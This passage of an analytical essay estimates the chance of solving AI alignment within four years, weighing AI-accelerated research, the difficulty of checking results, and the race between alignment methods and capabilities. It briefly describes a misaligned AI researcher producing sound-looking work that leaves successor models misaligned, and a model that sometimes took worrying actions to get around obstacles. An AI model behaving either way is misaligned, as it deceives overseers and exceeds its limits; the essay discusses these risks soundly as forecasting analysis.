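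The records are still useful. Without them, forecasters have only the plan and the planners' confidence, and plans have a poor track record. The counts are most useful for ruling out some forecasts. Apart from the recent conjectures, none of these comparisons supports treating a four-year date as more likely than not to be met.

### Whether AI researchers make the old rates obsolete

The best reason to set the old rates aside is that people did nearly all the work in those programmes, while AI now does much of the research. Fortune reported that OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly do the work of large, first-rate research teams, including in AI, as soon as early 2027. In early 2026, Leike's team was already using Claude to write almost all its research code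 and read most of the transcripts of model behaviour.

If AI multiplies the speed of research by k, the old conjecture rate gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.04k) within four years. That is 18% for a fivefold speed-up and 33% for a tenfold one. In August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday. If each were as useful as a human one, research labour would have roughly quadrupled, and the chance would be 15%. In mathematics the rate rose 77-fold, far more than one would have predicted from any measure of added labour.

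Nobody has measured the equivalent figure for alignment, and it probably differs a lot between fields. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but generally less for the more severe ones. The number that attackers were known to have exploited had risen much more slowly still. A large increase in alignment papers could likewise bring only a small increase in the results that matter.

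Gott's rule also gives a different estimate if we count work instead of years. If the next four years bring as much alignment research as the previous 25, the chance of a solution in that time rises from 14% to 50%. AI agents could easily supply that much labour, but it is less clear whether it would be the right kind, mainly because somebody has to check the results.

#### Checking the answer

Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results OpenAI released in October came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within days and repaired 14 others. A person still has to judge whether the statements in Lean match the original problems, and nobody had yet confirmed that they did.

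Nobody has written a formal definition of alignment that a computer could check. Some parts of alignment research have good measures, and Leike thinks automated researchers can make progress on those. But his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress.

Checking also matters more in alignment because the AI system doing the research may itself be misaligned. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on the goals of the system that wrote the proof, but a misaligned system doing alignment research could produce work that looks sound and leaves its successors misaligned too. Hubinger supports automating the research, but warns that making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard problems of alignment. A commenter on Leike's essay raised the concern that thousands of copies of one model may all make the same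 mistake, whereas human scientists catch one another's errors partly because they make different ones.

The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose that, with AI, there is a 95% chance of finding a solution within four years, but only a 20% chance that anyone can then show convincingly that it works. OpenAI's definition of success included convincing the machine learning and safety community, so the chance of meeting it would be 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. Replacing the 95% with 19% lowers the average of the five comparisons from 30% to 15%. The 20% is a guess, but raising it to 50% would raise the average only from 15% to 20%.

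#### Keeping up with the systems

Mathematics is also cumulative, as djbinder notes, and a theorem stays proven. A method that aligns one model, however, may fail on the next. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview, which it first gave to selected organisations in April 2026, its best-aligned release so far. It also said the model was much more capable, worked more independently, and sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles. If a model misbehaves half as often per task but people give it three times as many tasks to do on its own, the number of incidents rises by half.

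AI speeds up both alignment research and the development of more capable models. The same agents that test alignment methods also help to build the next model, and Pachocki says that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence. As a crude illustration, suppose that today's methods work for systems up to half as capable as the newest ones. If the capability level they can handle triples every year while the capability of the newest systems doubles, the methods catch up in about 20 months. If the rates are reversed, the methods never catch up, even though they improve every year.

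This makes the calendar date less important than it was for Apollo. NASA could have landed in 1971 with no harm except to its reputation, but an alignment method has to be ready before the systems that need it. Developers can also gain time by slowing the growth of capability. If they held capability constant in the same example, methods whose reach doubled every year would catch up in a year. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish proposals on how governments could control the pace of AI development, or to explain why it has not.
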